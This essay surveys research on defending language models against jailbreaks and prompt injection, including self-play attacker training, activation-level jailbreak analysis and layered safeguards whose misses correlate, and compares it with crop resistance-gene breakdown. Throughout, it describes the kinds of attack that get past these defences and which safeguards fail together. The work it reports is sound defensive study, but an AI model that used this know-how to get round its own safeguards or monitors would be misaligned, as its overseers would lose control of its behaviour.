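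In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) kept the attacks fixed but regenerated the answers. Ordinary output training uses refusals that the original model wrote before training started. In the newer method, the model in training writes a new answer to the jailbreak at each step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, then scores each word of that answer. The penalty for a word is log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the probability that the model in training gave the word and *q* is the frozen copy's probability. If *p* is 50% and *q* is 0.5%, the penalty is log 100, or about 4.6. Training therefore corrects the mistakes the model currently makes, instead of teaching it to copy one fixed refusal.

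The two methods did almost equally well against fixed attacks, which succeeded 0% to 4% of the time under the older method and 0% to 1% under the newer one. A newly trained attacker succeeded on 12% of requests to Qwen3-4B under the older method and on none under the newer one. On Qwen3-8B the figures were 4% and 1%. The paper's abstract gives a larger average gap, which these figures do not support. The methods tied on GPT-OSS-20B, but the older one left that model unfit for other work, with scores below 10% on three general tests.

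After ordinary output training on Qwen3-8B, the attacker succeeded on 30% of requests in the study by Shah and colleagues and 4% in the study by Han and colleagues. Two researchers worked on both studies, but the studies used different training settings and different AI judges, so each study's comparison between its own methods is more trustworthy than any single success rate.

### Attacking the activations instead of the text

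Writing attacks as text is slow, and no collection of them is complete. Latent adversarial training doesn't need written attacks. While the model processes a plain harmful request, the researcher adds *λv* to its activations *h*, where *v* is a direction that pushes the model towards complying and *λ* sets the strength of the push. The model then learns to refuse despite the push. In principle this could protect against any jailbreak that has a similar effect on the activations, whatever its wording.

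*Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier versions of the method trained models against too narrow a range of behaviour. Some pushed the model towards one fixed harmful answer, and others removed a single direction associated with refusal. Both mostly make the model comply directly, while real jailbreaks also lead it to answer in role-play, program code or other languages.

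They tested four earlier methods and their own on three models. The results for Qwen2.5-7B show the problem most clearly. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how much harmful help the answers gave.

| Type of attack | No defence | Four earlier methods | Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-optimised text | 49.9 | 4.0–6.9 | 1.3 |
| Requests in other languages | 15.8 | 5.6–6.4 | 3.7 |
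| Code-based | 23.3 | 18.9–20.2 | 6.3 |

The earlier methods worked well against optimised text and fairly well against attacks in other languages, but they barely affected the code-based attack. The same happened on the other two models. Testing without that attack would not have revealed the weakness.

To broaden the training, Chen and colleagues learn many pushes at once. They record how much each push shifts the activations deeper in the model, put these shifts into the columns of a matrix, and choose the pushes that maximise the matrix's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. This favours shifts that are large and different from each other. Two identical shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of √2 (about 1.41), while two perpendicular ones have a nuclear norm of 2. The learned pushes produced several kinds of harmful answer, including role-play, code and other languages,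 although nobody had specified those kinds in advance.

Chen and colleagues then varied the number of pushes while keeping everything else the same. Training with one push aimed at a fixed answer gave some protection, and training with 512 gave much more. The 64 most dissimilar pushes did as well as all 512, so variety mattered more than quantity, as in *Rapid Response*.

This is good evidence that narrow training caused the weakness, but the code-based attack was not completely new to the improved model, because some of the pushes had already made it answer in code. Chen and colleagues also tested established attack methods and did not train a new attacker on the defended models, so the low scores may not hold against attacks adapted to those models. The improved method also raised Qwen's refusal rate on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones from 5.6% to 12.5%, though the earlier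 methods had raised it to between 15% and 22%.

### Regenerating attacks as the model changes

A fixed collection of attacks becomes less useful once the model has learned to resist it, but automated attackers can supply new ones. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applied this idea to jailbreaks and prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a trained attacker that searched for weaknesses in the company's browser agent so that OpenAI could patch them.

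Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, went further by training the attacker and its targets together, a method called self-play. GPT-Red is an OpenAI model that specialises in prompt injection. OpenAI trained it with about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on its main models, and does not release it. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The system picks a task, a defender model and a place where the attacker may insert text, such as one web page or one email.
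2. The attacker receives a goal, such as stealing simulated private data. It tries attacks on the defender, sees what happens and submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that changes something a real attacker could not reach.
4. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task.
5. Both models update before the next round.

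In smaller experiments, the attacker's success rate fell each time the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. Barley breeders saw a similar cycle as their major genes against mildew failed one after another. But the defenders in self-play became steadily more robust to attacks that OpenAI had kept out of training. They also ended up more robust than defenders trained against a fixed attacker, even one that could refine its attempts by querying the defender.

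An attacker trained against one defender may learn only a narrow class of attacks, as often happened when Wallace and colleagues tried it. They got more variety by using many defenders with different strengths, since no single attack beat them all.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which come from the user, work on GPT-5.6 Sol. An early version of GPT-Red discovered attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and now succeed less than 10% of the time. Indirect attacks are hidden in web pages, emails and other outside material. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives their success rates as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the three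 models in the GPT-5.6 family.

These figures mostly measure resistance to the attacker that supplied the training data. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on attacks and settings it had not trained on. They trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back from training one dataset from each type of task, and all coding-agent tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best case. Some of the remaining failures may be errors in the automatic grading. Even so, the model was less robust in unfamiliar conditions than one would expect from the 0.05% figure.

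GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people wrote for a public prompt injection contest in 2025, apart from one that the automatic grader misjudged. The contestants were attacking older models, so their attacks were not adapted to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's attacks would probably have been harder to resist. In OpenAI's recreation of the contest, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants.

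OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on prompt injections from GPT-Red, which had practised less on jailbreaks than on prompt injection. The training did not noticeably improve resistance to jailbreaks. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports that Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5 against difficult jailbreaks spread over several messages. On one set of prompt injections, robustness rose from 42% for GPT-5.1 to 91% for Sol. OpenAI calls the jailbreak results directional and not definitive. They still suggest that a model can generalise well within one type of attack and gain little against another, since ignoring an instruction in a web page is a different skill from recognising a disguised request.

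Direct training on jailbreaks had more effect on GPT-6 Astra, which refused over 90% of the attacks in OpenAI's automated test. Half of those attacks came from an attacker Astra had not trained against. Assuming that half was spread evenly across the categories, we can estimate Astra's lowest possible refusal rate against the unfamiliar attacker. Astra let through 2.7% of the high-risk biology attacks. Even if all of these came from the unfamiliar attacker, Astra would still have refused 94.6% of that attacker's biology prompts. The equivalent figure for cybersecurity is 83%. The training therefore carried over to another attacker, though both attackers may have used similar techniques, and neither had trained against Astra's final version.

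### Do different jailbreaks work the same way inside a model?

If all jailbreaks worked through the same internal mechanism, a defence could act on that mechanism without having seen every kind of attack. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked for one using 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each type, they recorded a model's activations on a request with and without the jailbreak, and averaged the difference over many requests:

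*v* = average of [*a*(with jailbreak) − *a*(without jailbreak)].

The result, which they call a jailbreak vector, is the typical shift that this type of jailbreak causes. They then compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Across four models that were easy to jailbreak, the average similarity was between 0.49 and 0.66. The jailbreak vectors were much less similar to two control vectors, one for happiness and one for a switch to Italian that did not jailbreak the models.

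Ball and colleagues also tested whether the shared part of the shift mattered. They took jailbreaks that had worked and subtracted the vector for a different type of jailbreak from the model's activations. The success rate fell substantially on all four models, far more than when they subtracted a random vector of the same length. Qwen1.5-14B went back to refusing consistently. Vectors from readable jailbreaks even worked against algorithm-optimised jailbreaks that look like nonsense to a person.

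Reduced recognition of harmful requests is the most obvious candidate for the shared mechanism, but it leaves much of the similarity between the vectors unexplained. On most of the models, successful jailbreaks did weaken the activations associated with harmful requests. But the jailbreaks that weakened them most were not clearly the most successful, and the vectors remained nearly as similar when Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness component. Some of the similarity may arise because any successful jailbreak gets a model to answer instead of refuse, which would make it a result of success rather than its cause. The subtraction experiment makes that less likely to be the full explanation, but it does not identify the mechanism.

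Shah and colleagues found related evidence by calculating the average change that activation training had made, a single direction for each layer. On Qwen3-8B, adding this direction to the original model made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the trained model made it comply again. At moderate strength, adding the direction caused almost no refusals of harmless requests, but at the highest strength the model refused about 21% of them. Adding and subtracting both worked this clearly only on the two Qwen models. On the other three models, the effect was partial or only one of the two worked.

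The evidence is weakest for attacks that hide a request in another format. Ball and colleagues left out most encoded jailbreaks and those that take several messages, and on the better-protected Llama models they could test only two or three types, because the others rarely worked. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that these gaps matter. They tested an earlier method that trains a model to refuse even after researchers remove its refusal direction. If every jailbreak worked by suppressing that direction, the method should also have stopped their code-based attack. On Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the score for optimised text from 49.9 to 6.2, but the score for the code-based attack only from 23.3 to 18.9. Many jailbreaks that state their request in ordinary language may therefore share a mechanism that does not extend to requests the model has to decode first.

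A future jailbreak might not need a mechanism that all known jailbreaks share. Barley with *mlo* resistance lacks something the mildew fungus uses to enter the plant. A defence that detects a typical shift in activations is more like a receptor, since an attacker may succeed without causing that shift. The closest test so far is the new attacker that Shah and colleagues trained against activation training, because it was rewarded only for jailbreaks that worked despite a defence on the activations. It found no jailbreaks on two of the five models, but on Gemma it succeeded on a third of the requests.

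## Do several defences together last longer than one?

Breeders and AI developers often use several defences together because any single one may fail. Breeders call a variety with several resistance genes against one disease a pyramid, while developers speak of layered safeguards. An attack that gets past one defence should then face another. This helps less if a single change in the attack can defeat several defences at once.

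### The arithmetic of pyramids

Suppose a fungus needs one mutation to evade gene A and a different one to evade gene B, and each mutation occurs in one spore in ten million. If the mutations are independent, the chance of finding both in the same spore is

10^-7 × 10^-7 = 10^-14.

An epidemic of 10^12 spores, as in the earlier example, would contain about 100,000 spores able to evade gene A, but on average only 0.01 double mutants able to evade both genes. On a plant with both genes, gene B would still stop the spores that evade only gene A.

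The calculation fails if farmers also grow a variety that has only gene A. Spores that evade gene A can multiply on that variety. If they come to make up a tenth of the population, there are 10^11 of them, and each needs only one more mutation. The expected number of double mutants is then

10^11 × 10^-7 = 10^4,

which is a million times as many as before. The fungus has adapted in two steps, and each step gave it an advantage. Pilet-Nayel and colleagues note that breeding programmes often use the same genes independently and without checks, so pathogens probably overcome many pyramids gradually.

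Breeders of European oilseed rape used blackleg resistance genes one at a time, which left fewer effective genes to combine. *Breeding and management of major resistance genes to stem canker/blackleg in Brassica* (Vasquez-Teuber, Rouxel and colleagues, 2024) traces the history in France. *Rlm2* was released in 1970 and failed in 1972, *Rlm4* lasted from 1971 until possibly the late 1990s, *Rlm1* from 1992 to 1999, and *Rlm7* from 2002 to 2022. A variety that combined all four genes would now face a fungus that has adapted to each of them.

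Bourguet (2016), in *Combining Selective Pressures to Enhance the Durability of Disease Resistance Genes*, says that a pyramid needs independent mutations, no existing strains that can overcome the genes, and genes that work in different ways. Sexual reproduction weakens a pyramid, because two strains that each evade one gene can produce offspring that evade both.

*Rlm3* and *Rlm7* did not meet the independence condition, although they looked like a good pair. *Rlm7* detects a fungal protein called AvrLm4-7, which also hides a second protein, AvrLm3, from *Rlm3*. If the fungus deletes the gene for AvrLm4-7, it escapes *Rlm7* but exposes AvrLm3, and *Rlm3* stops it. However, a small change in AvrLm4-7 can stop *Rlm7* from detecting it while it still hides AvrLm3, so one mutation defeats both genes. Vasquez-Teuber and colleagues cite the French varieties that combine *Rlm3* and *Rlm7* as an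 example of how a pyramid can make breakdown easier.

The failure of a pyramid also does more damage. Bourguet points out that the risk is the probability of breakdown multiplied by the damage it does, and that a strain that overcomes a pyramid takes several genes out of use at once. If breeders have no other genes ready, a pyramid's breakdown could be more damaging even if it happens less often.

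### Pyramids in a simulation and in the field

*Assessing the durability and efficiency of landscape-based strategies to deploy plant resistance* (Rimbaud et al., 2018) also simulated pyramids against rust. Each run covered 50 years and about 150 fields, with the resistant variety in 80% of them and an ordinary variety in the rest. The researchers counted a major gene as overcome once strains that could evade it had caused 50,000 infections on resistant plants, enough that those strains were unlikely to die out. In some runs, the gene was still effective after 50 years.

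| Resistant variety | Average time until the major gene failed |
|---|---|
| One major gene | Less than 1 year |
| One major gene and partial resistance, 50% effective | Barely longer than with the gene alone |
| One major gene and partial resistance, 90% effective | 11.0 to 30.9 years, depending on how it slowed the fungus |
| Two major genes | 20.7 years |

The absolute times mean little, because the researchers chose a mutation rate (one spore in 10,000 for each gene) high enough to make a single gene fail within a year. The large gap between one gene and two is more informative. But the conditions favoured the two-gene variety, since no field had either gene alone, and even so it lasted from 0.9 years to the full 50 in the middle 90% of runs.

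Double mutants usually appeared early in the simulation, but they took 8.3 years on average to infect their first resistant plant. This delay, rather than the mutants' rarity, protected the pyramid. Each mutation halved the fungus's infection rate on ordinary plants, so a double mutant had a quarter of the normal rate until it reached a resistant field. Many also died out between seasons. A pyramid might fail much sooner in a real crop if the mutations reduced the fungus's infection rate by less.

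The variety with two major genes had the least disease over the 50 years, with 22% of its tissue diseased on average, compared with 37% for the variety with one. Partial resistance that slowed the fungus's life cycle did almost as well by itself, at 25%, and adding a major gene lowered this only to 24%. A grower who cares more about yield than about how long a particular gene lasts might therefore choose the partial resistance.

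Combining a major gene with partial resistance has worked better in field trials than in the simulation. Brun and colleagues spent five years growing oilseed rape with the blackleg resistance gene *Rlm6*, some of it also carrying the quantitative resistance of the variety Darmor. Amas and colleagues report that the plants with both had fewer leaf lesions and less stem disease until the fifth year. The fungus on these plants produced fewer spores for the next season, and the share of strains able to evade *Rlm6* did not change. When researchers kept exposing the fungus to *Rlm6*, it took eight years to overcome the gene in partially resistant plants and three in otherwise susceptible ones.

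*Rlm6* stops the fungus in the seed leaves, and Darmor's resistance slows whatever gets through as it grows down the leaf stalk into the stem. This keeps the fungus population smaller, so it contains fewer mutants, and those mutants spread more slowly.

Palloix and colleagues reported a similar result in 2009 for peppers and potato virus Y. The virus had rapidly overcome one version of the *pvr2* gene, but that version lasted significantly longer under the same experimental conditions when the plants also had three sources of partial resistance. Pilet-Nayel and colleagues give three reasons from later research: the virus multiplied less, it needed more mutations to evade the gene, and the variants that could evade it took longer to become common. Only the need for more mutations matches the usual argument for pyramids. The other two effects come from weakening the virus.

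### Pyramids, mixtures and rotation

Breeders who have two resistance genes can put both in the same plant. Alternatively, farmers can sow a mixture of two varieties with one gene each, or alternate the varieties from year to year. Djian-Caporalino, Palloix and colleagues (2014), in *Pyramiding, alternating or mixing*, compared all three options against the root-knot nematode, a microscopic worm that causes swellings called galls on roots. For three years, in a plastic tunnel in southern France, they grew peppers in summer, with the resistance genes *Me1* and *Me3*, and susceptible lettuces in winter.

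Root damage, scored from 0 to 10, was above 9 every year on susceptible peppers and never exceeded 0.2 on peppers with both genes. In the mixture, damage to the *Me3* plants rose from 0.29 in the first year to 2.75 in the third, while the *Me1* plants stayed free of galls. Peppers with both genes also reduced the number of worms in the soil, because worms entered the roots and died there. A kilogram of soil from those plots produced 596 egg masses on a test plant before the first crop and about 3 after it, and the lettuces benefited too.

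Rotating the two resistance genes had mixed results. Soil infestation doubled in the first year, when the plots had only *Me3* peppers and worms able to evade *Me3* multiplied. It fell by 91% the next year, when the plots had *Me1* peppers, which those worms could not infect. It rose again when *Me3* peppers were replanted. Alternating the genes let farmers reuse *Me3* after it had failed, but only if they kept going back to *Me1*.

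The researchers concluded that the pyramid was the safest strategy, but the trial gives stronger evidence about disease than about durability. After three years, the pyramid had reduced damage more than *Me1* alone, but it had not clearly lasted longer. No lasting population able to evade *Me1* emerged on the pyramid or on the partially resistant peppers that had only *Me1*. The one sign of adaptation to *Me1* came from a hybrid with a susceptible variety, where a few worms survived on new plants.

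A mixture works mainly by slowing the epidemic. If half the plants have gene A and half have gene B, a spore that evades only gene A will, about half the time, land on a plant it cannot infect. But it can still multiply on the other half of the plants, whereas it could not infect any plant in a pyramid. Zhu and colleagues (2000) tested mixtures of rice varieties against blast, a fungal disease, in the Chinese province of Yunnan, and Djian-Caporalino and colleagues call the mixtures' success in controlling the disease striking. But Bourguet warns that most comparisons of such strategies last only one or a few seasons, too short to show whether the pathogen adapts.

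Models do not consistently favour pyramids either. In one that Bourguet cites, the pathogen evolved no differently against a pyramid than against a random mixture of plants with one gene each. In another, which Pilet-Nayel and colleagues mention, a patchwork of resistant and susceptible fields lasted at least as long as a pyramid. Bourguet still ranks pyramids first, partly because pesticides tend to stay effective longer when combined than when used in other ways, and partly because several western European wheats with combined genes have resisted yellow rust for more than 15 years.

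### When can developers multiply failure rates?

The case for layered safeguards often rests on the same multiplication as the case for pyramids. If a filter on prompts misses 10% of jailbreaks and a check on answers also misses 10%, the two together should miss 1%. This is correct only if a jailbreak that gets past the filter is no more likely than any other to get past the check. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that see the same input:

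*p*₁₂ = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of attacks that each layer misses, *p*₁₂ is the share that both miss, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. When both layers miss 10%, the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*:

| Correlation between misses | Share of attacks that both layers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% |
| 1 | 10% |

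At a correlation of 0.4, a second layer still cuts the misses by about half. But a developer who had multiplied the two layers' miss rates would expect a tenfold cut.

Defences that share training data or internal signals can miss the same attacks. Two classifiers trained on the same collection of jailbreaks may have learned the same shortcuts, and a jailbreak that avoids those shortcuts gets past both. Several safeguards may also read the activations of one model or depend on its tendency to refuse, so an input that disturbs the model may mislead all of them. Such a failure would be the AI version of *Rlm3* and *Rlm7*, where one change defeats two defences that look separate.

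Misses can also coincide when the layers have nothing in common, simply because some attacks are harder to detect. Suppose 10% of attacks are hard, and each layer misses 55% of the hard ones and 5% of the rest. Each layer then misses 10% overall. Even if the layers are independent on any given attack, the share that both miss is

0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² ≈ 3.3%,

or more than three times what multiplication predicts. Building the second layer from different data would not remove this overlap.

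### How much does a second layer add?

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the overlap among safeguards that check the actions of AI agents, such as running commands. Of the 1,119 proposed actions in the test set, 560 were dangerous enough to block. One safeguard was a list of 174 text patterns and used no AI. The others were language models that judged each action.

| Pair of safeguards | Each missed alone | Both should miss, if independent | Both missed |
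|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The two defences of different kinds failed almost independently, while the two AI judges together let through almost five times as many dangerous actions as they would have if their misses were independent. Yang could not establish why the judges tend to miss the same actions. Depending on the method, the difficulty of the actions explained between 32% and 62% of the correlation, and the rest might reflect either shared weaknesses or difficulty that the method failed to capture.

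Yang also found that improving one layer does not necessarily improve the combined defence. Extra text patterns for cloud services cut the pattern list's own misses by 20%, but they caught nothing that any set of three AI judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself, still caught a few that the judges had missed. A developer choosing a second layer should therefore check which candidate stops the attacks that get past the first.

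The good result for text patterns comes with two warnings. First, the project behind the list had added patterns after seeing failures in some of the test cases. The list missed 53% of cases from an unfamiliar domain. On a separate test set from a third party, where every safeguard missed most cases, the list's pairings with AI judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Second, nobody in the study was trying to get past the safeguards, and an attacker who knows the patterns can avoid them all.

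Alotaibi and Ahmed did use attackers that knew the defence. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected model, and attacked each one alone and then in combination. Without safeguards, the attack got harmful answers to 74% of 100 requests. A separate AI classifier cut this to 3%, while the best of the other six safeguards only cut it to 65%.

With the strong classifier in place, it was hard to tell whether the other layers added anything, so the researchers also tested the six weak ones without it. The attack succeeded on 57% of requests. Multiplying the six separate success rates predicts only 14%, which is too low mostly because it counts the model's own refusals six times. A more careful prediction, based on the requests that got past every layer when each was tested alone, was 47%, which was still too low. The six layers together did better than the best one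 alone, but none of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member.

Alotaibi and Ahmed expected that safeguards around the same model might share weaknesses, but could not show that they did. Requests that got past one safeguard tended to get past another, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 among the six weak layers. But the results of two separate runs of the same attack on the unprotected model were correlated just as closely, at 0.62. Much of the overlap therefore arose because some requests were easy to get answered whichever safeguards were in use.

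The layers also produced many false positives. The unprotected model refused 8% of a set of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones, and the full set of seven safeguards refused 83%. That includes 23 of 100 requests that no safeguard had refused by itself, because some layers changed the text that later layers worked on. One advantage of overlap between layers is that it reduces false positives. If two layers each block 1% of harmless requests, together they block almost 2% when their mistakes are independent and only 1% when their mistakes coincide.

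### Checking the request and the answer

Layers are most likely to fail separately when they check different things. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) combines changes to the request with a check on the answer. Before the model responds, the system marks the user's message as data and adds a reminder of the model's safety obligations. The same model then rereads its answer without seeing the user's message and replaces anything it judges harmful with a refusal.

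They tested the defence on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, first with a fixed set of 300 harmful requests and then with an AI attacker that had ten attempts at each. The table gives the attack success rates:

| Defence | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
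| Marking the message as data | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Both, plus a check on the answer | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

Most of the benefit came from checking the answer. On Qwen, marking the message let 20.3% of the fixed requests through, and adding the safety reminder lowered this only to 18.3%. Adding the check on the answer reduced it to 9.7%. Bayoumi and colleagues explain that both changes to the request depend on the model following an instruction while it reads the attacker's text. The check examines only the answer, so it isn't exposed to the attacker's text directly.

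They also report that 73% of the requests that succeeded against the marking defence succeeded against the reminder. The reminder failed on 60% of all requests, so the overlap would have been 60% if the two defences failed independently. The failures are therefore correlated, but the correlation works out at about 0.3, which is lower than the 73% might suggest.

The check also added relatively few false positives. The full defence raised refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking requests from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. The check on the answer caused only 16 of the 49 wrong refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. A developer might get much of the protection with fewer wrong refusals by keeping the check and dropping one of the changes to the request, but Bayoumi and colleagues did not test that combination.

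How developers connect the layers also matters, because two defences can back each other up only if both check every request. In an earlier design, a classifier first screened requests for risk, and the system applied its other defences only to those it flagged. The classifier classified 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

Even the best combination failed on 45% of requests to Qwen after ten attempts, and Alotaibi and Ahmed note that other researchers have defeated complete layered pipelines. The history of gene pyramids in crops suggests that attackers might succeed by learning to beat one layer at a time. If so, developers could benefit from revealing less about why a request failed, but the evidence for this is weak so far. When Bayoumi and colleagues hid Qwen's replies from the attacker, its success against the layered defence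 fell from 48 to 41 requests out of 100, a difference that could be chance. Most of the attacker's gain came from having more attempts.

### Do users gain when providers differ?

Different AI companies use different models and safeguards, much as neighbouring farms may grow different varieties. Whether this protects anyone depends on what the attacker wants. Someone looking for forbidden help can try every provider and needs only one to fail. If three providers each had an independent 10% chance of answering a particular harmful request, the chance that at least one would answer is

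1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

Variety among providers makes misuse easier in this case, and the provider with the weakest defences matters most. FAR.AI's cost estimates suggest that those defences can be very weak.

Prompt injection is closer to crop disease in a field. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page cannot choose which company's model will read it. If the instructions work on only one provider's model, and that provider has 30% of the users, the other 70% are safe from that attack. Variety among models then protects users in the same way that a mixture of rice varieties protects its plants.

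The size of the gain depends on how often an attack that works on one model also works on another. Bayoumi and colleagues took the jailbreaks that had beaten a defended Qwen and tried each once on Llama with the same defence, and 7% succeeded. Ordinary benchmark requests succeeded against the defended versions of Llama 4% to 8% of the time, so success on Qwen seems to have given a jailbreak little or no advantage on Llama. This was one test on two small models, and it covered jailbreaks but not prompt injections. The attacker had also fitted each jailbreak to Qwen's responses, and jailbreaks developed against several models at once would probably transfer better.

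Jailbreaks have transferred much more readily between models from the same company than between models from different companies. For example, public prompts jailbroke both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, and the DeepSeek jailbreak still worked on the company's next model. Users who move to a newer model from the same provider may gain less protection from known attacks than those who switch providers, unless the company has fixed the old jailbreaks.

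Defences from separate companies can still share a weakness. Yang's AI judges came from two companies, and every pair of them had correlated misses when Yang counted only an outright block as a success. A judge from a third company showed the same pattern. Providers may also use the same classifier around different models. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the strong classifier blocked the same share of attacks whether it protected Vicuna or Llama 2, because it used only the prompt. If many providers relied on that classifier, one way around it could work on all of them, just as Ug99 could infect wheats from many breeders that all depended on *Sr31*.

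## What can a strong narrow defence hide or cost?

When one layer of a defence stops nearly every attack, it is hard to tell how well the other layers would work without it. Plant breeders have discussed this problem since the 1960s. They also have a well-documented case of a resistance gene that protected a crop from one disease and exposed it to another.

### The Vertifolia effect

Vertifolia was a potato variety with strong major-gene resistance to late blight. When the pathogen overcame those genes, Vertifolia turned out to have less quantitative resistance than varieties with fewer major genes. Van der Plank described the case in his 1963 book. Pathologists now use the term "Vertifolia effect" for the loss of quantitative resistance while a major gene keeps disease away.

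The effect has two parts. First, the major gene hides differences in resistance between plants. Suppose disease would cover 20% of the leaves on one breeding line and 60% on another. If both lines also carry a major gene that stops 199 of every 200 infections, the figures fall to about 0.1% and 0.3%. A breeder who scores leaves by eye would rate the two lines the same, and would learn which was better only after the gene failed.

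Second, background resistance declines because breeders stop selecting for it. If a variety has 10 unlinked genes of small effect and a breeder crosses it with a parent that has none of them, the inbred offspring will carry five on average. About 5.5% will carry eight or more, and a breeder who can see disease can pick those. A breeder who can't will choose on yield and other traits, and will probably end up with about five. A second cross of the same kind would lower the average to 2.5. The decline would be faster if some of these genes also lowered yield, because selection for yield would then remove them.

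Breeders and pathologists often report the effect, but it is difficult to document and doesn't always occur, even in potatoes. Many potato varieties with major genes from the wild species *Solanum demissum* have more resistance in the field than varieties without them, even though late blight quickly produces races that overcome those genes. The defeated genes may still slow the pathogen a little, or breeders may have brought in other useful genes from the wild parent along with them. Vertifolia is also a single variety, and comparing it with others can't show how resistant it would have been if breeders had never used the major genes.

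The evidence that major genes hide differences is much better. In 2025 a new race of yellow rust overcame *Yr15*, a major gene in many British wheats. *First large-scale breakdown of Yr15 resistance to wheat yellow rust* describes tests of fungus samples from three varieties that had been highly resistant. All three samples could overcome *Yr15* when tested on 18 wheat lines with known resistance genes. Farmers Weekly's *Popular wheat varieties see dramatic falls in yellow rust ratings* reports that the race probably arose by mutation in late 2024, and that 12 of the 38 varieties on the Recommended List lost two to five points on the 1–9 resistance scale. Two of them were among the three most widely grown wheats in the country.

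*Large falls in winter wheat yellow rust disease resistance confirmed*, from AHDB, the farmer-funded body that publishes the list, explains that ratings hardly changed for other varieties that probably carry *Yr15*, because they had other effective genes against yellow rust. *Yr15* hid this difference while it worked. But some of those other genes may also be major genes, which could fail in the same way. The new ratings also don't show that *Yr15* caused background resistance to decline. To test that, someone would have to compare the 12 varieties with wheats of the same age bred without the gene.

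The Recommended List requires a minimum resistance rating of 3 for most cereal diseases and 4 for Septoria leaf blotch of wheat. Brown says this is meant to keep out varieties so susceptible that they spread disease to neighbouring farms. However, a field trial measures the combined effect of all a variety's genes, so a variety with one strong major gene and little other resistance can pass easily.

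Researchers look for the resistance that a major gene hides by infecting plants with pathogen races that overcome the gene. *Breeding oat for resistance to the crown rust pathogen Puccinia coronata* (Park, Boshoff and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of 14 oat lines that had resisted crown rust for eight years in a Minnesota nursery, where the fungus reproduces sexually and produces many races. Some of that resistance probably came from major genes. The study identified adult-plant resistance, which develops as the plant matures and is often partial, in four of the lines. In only two was it strong enough to protect the plants without major genes. Breeders can also keep major genes from hiding background resistance by selecting for background resistance first and adding major genes last.

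### Victoria oats

In the Vertifolia effect, the variety suffers after its major gene fails, but the oats American farmers grew in the 1940s suffered while their major gene still worked.

Between 1918 and 1930, the United States lost an average of more than 13.7 million bushels of oats a year to crown rust. Victoria, an oat variety that reached North America from South America in 1927, carried the resistance gene *Pc2*, and breeders used it in many of the varieties they released in the 1940s. Five of these (Vicland, Boone, Tama, Vikota and Cedar) came from crosses between Victoria and an older variety, Richland.

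Then a disease first described in 1946 began to kill them. The season in Iowa had been good enough for a record crop, but the harvest was only average. Murphy (1946), in *That New Oat Disease*, blamed a new blight and root rot that had reduced yields in many fields, by half in some. The disease, now called Victoria blight, caused widespread destruction in 20 states, according to the genome research centre JGI. Park and colleagues cite an estimate of losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

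The cause was a fungus, *Cochliobolus victoriae*, that feeds on dead plant cells. It attacks oats in three steps:

1. The fungus releases a toxin called victorin.
2. In oats with *Pc2*, the toxin sets off the plant's own defences, including the death of its cells.
3. The fungus feeds on the dead cells and spreads.

Cell death stops a rust fungus, which needs living tissue, but it helps the fungus that makes the toxin victorin. Researchers learned more from thale cress, which this fungus doesn't normally harm. Some plants do fall ill, and *Death Be Not Proud* reports that they must have a protein called LOV1 to be susceptible. It describes LOV1 as victorin's target. The protein belongs to the same family as many of the receptors that major resistance genes encode. In this case, the plant's defence response benefits the fungus.

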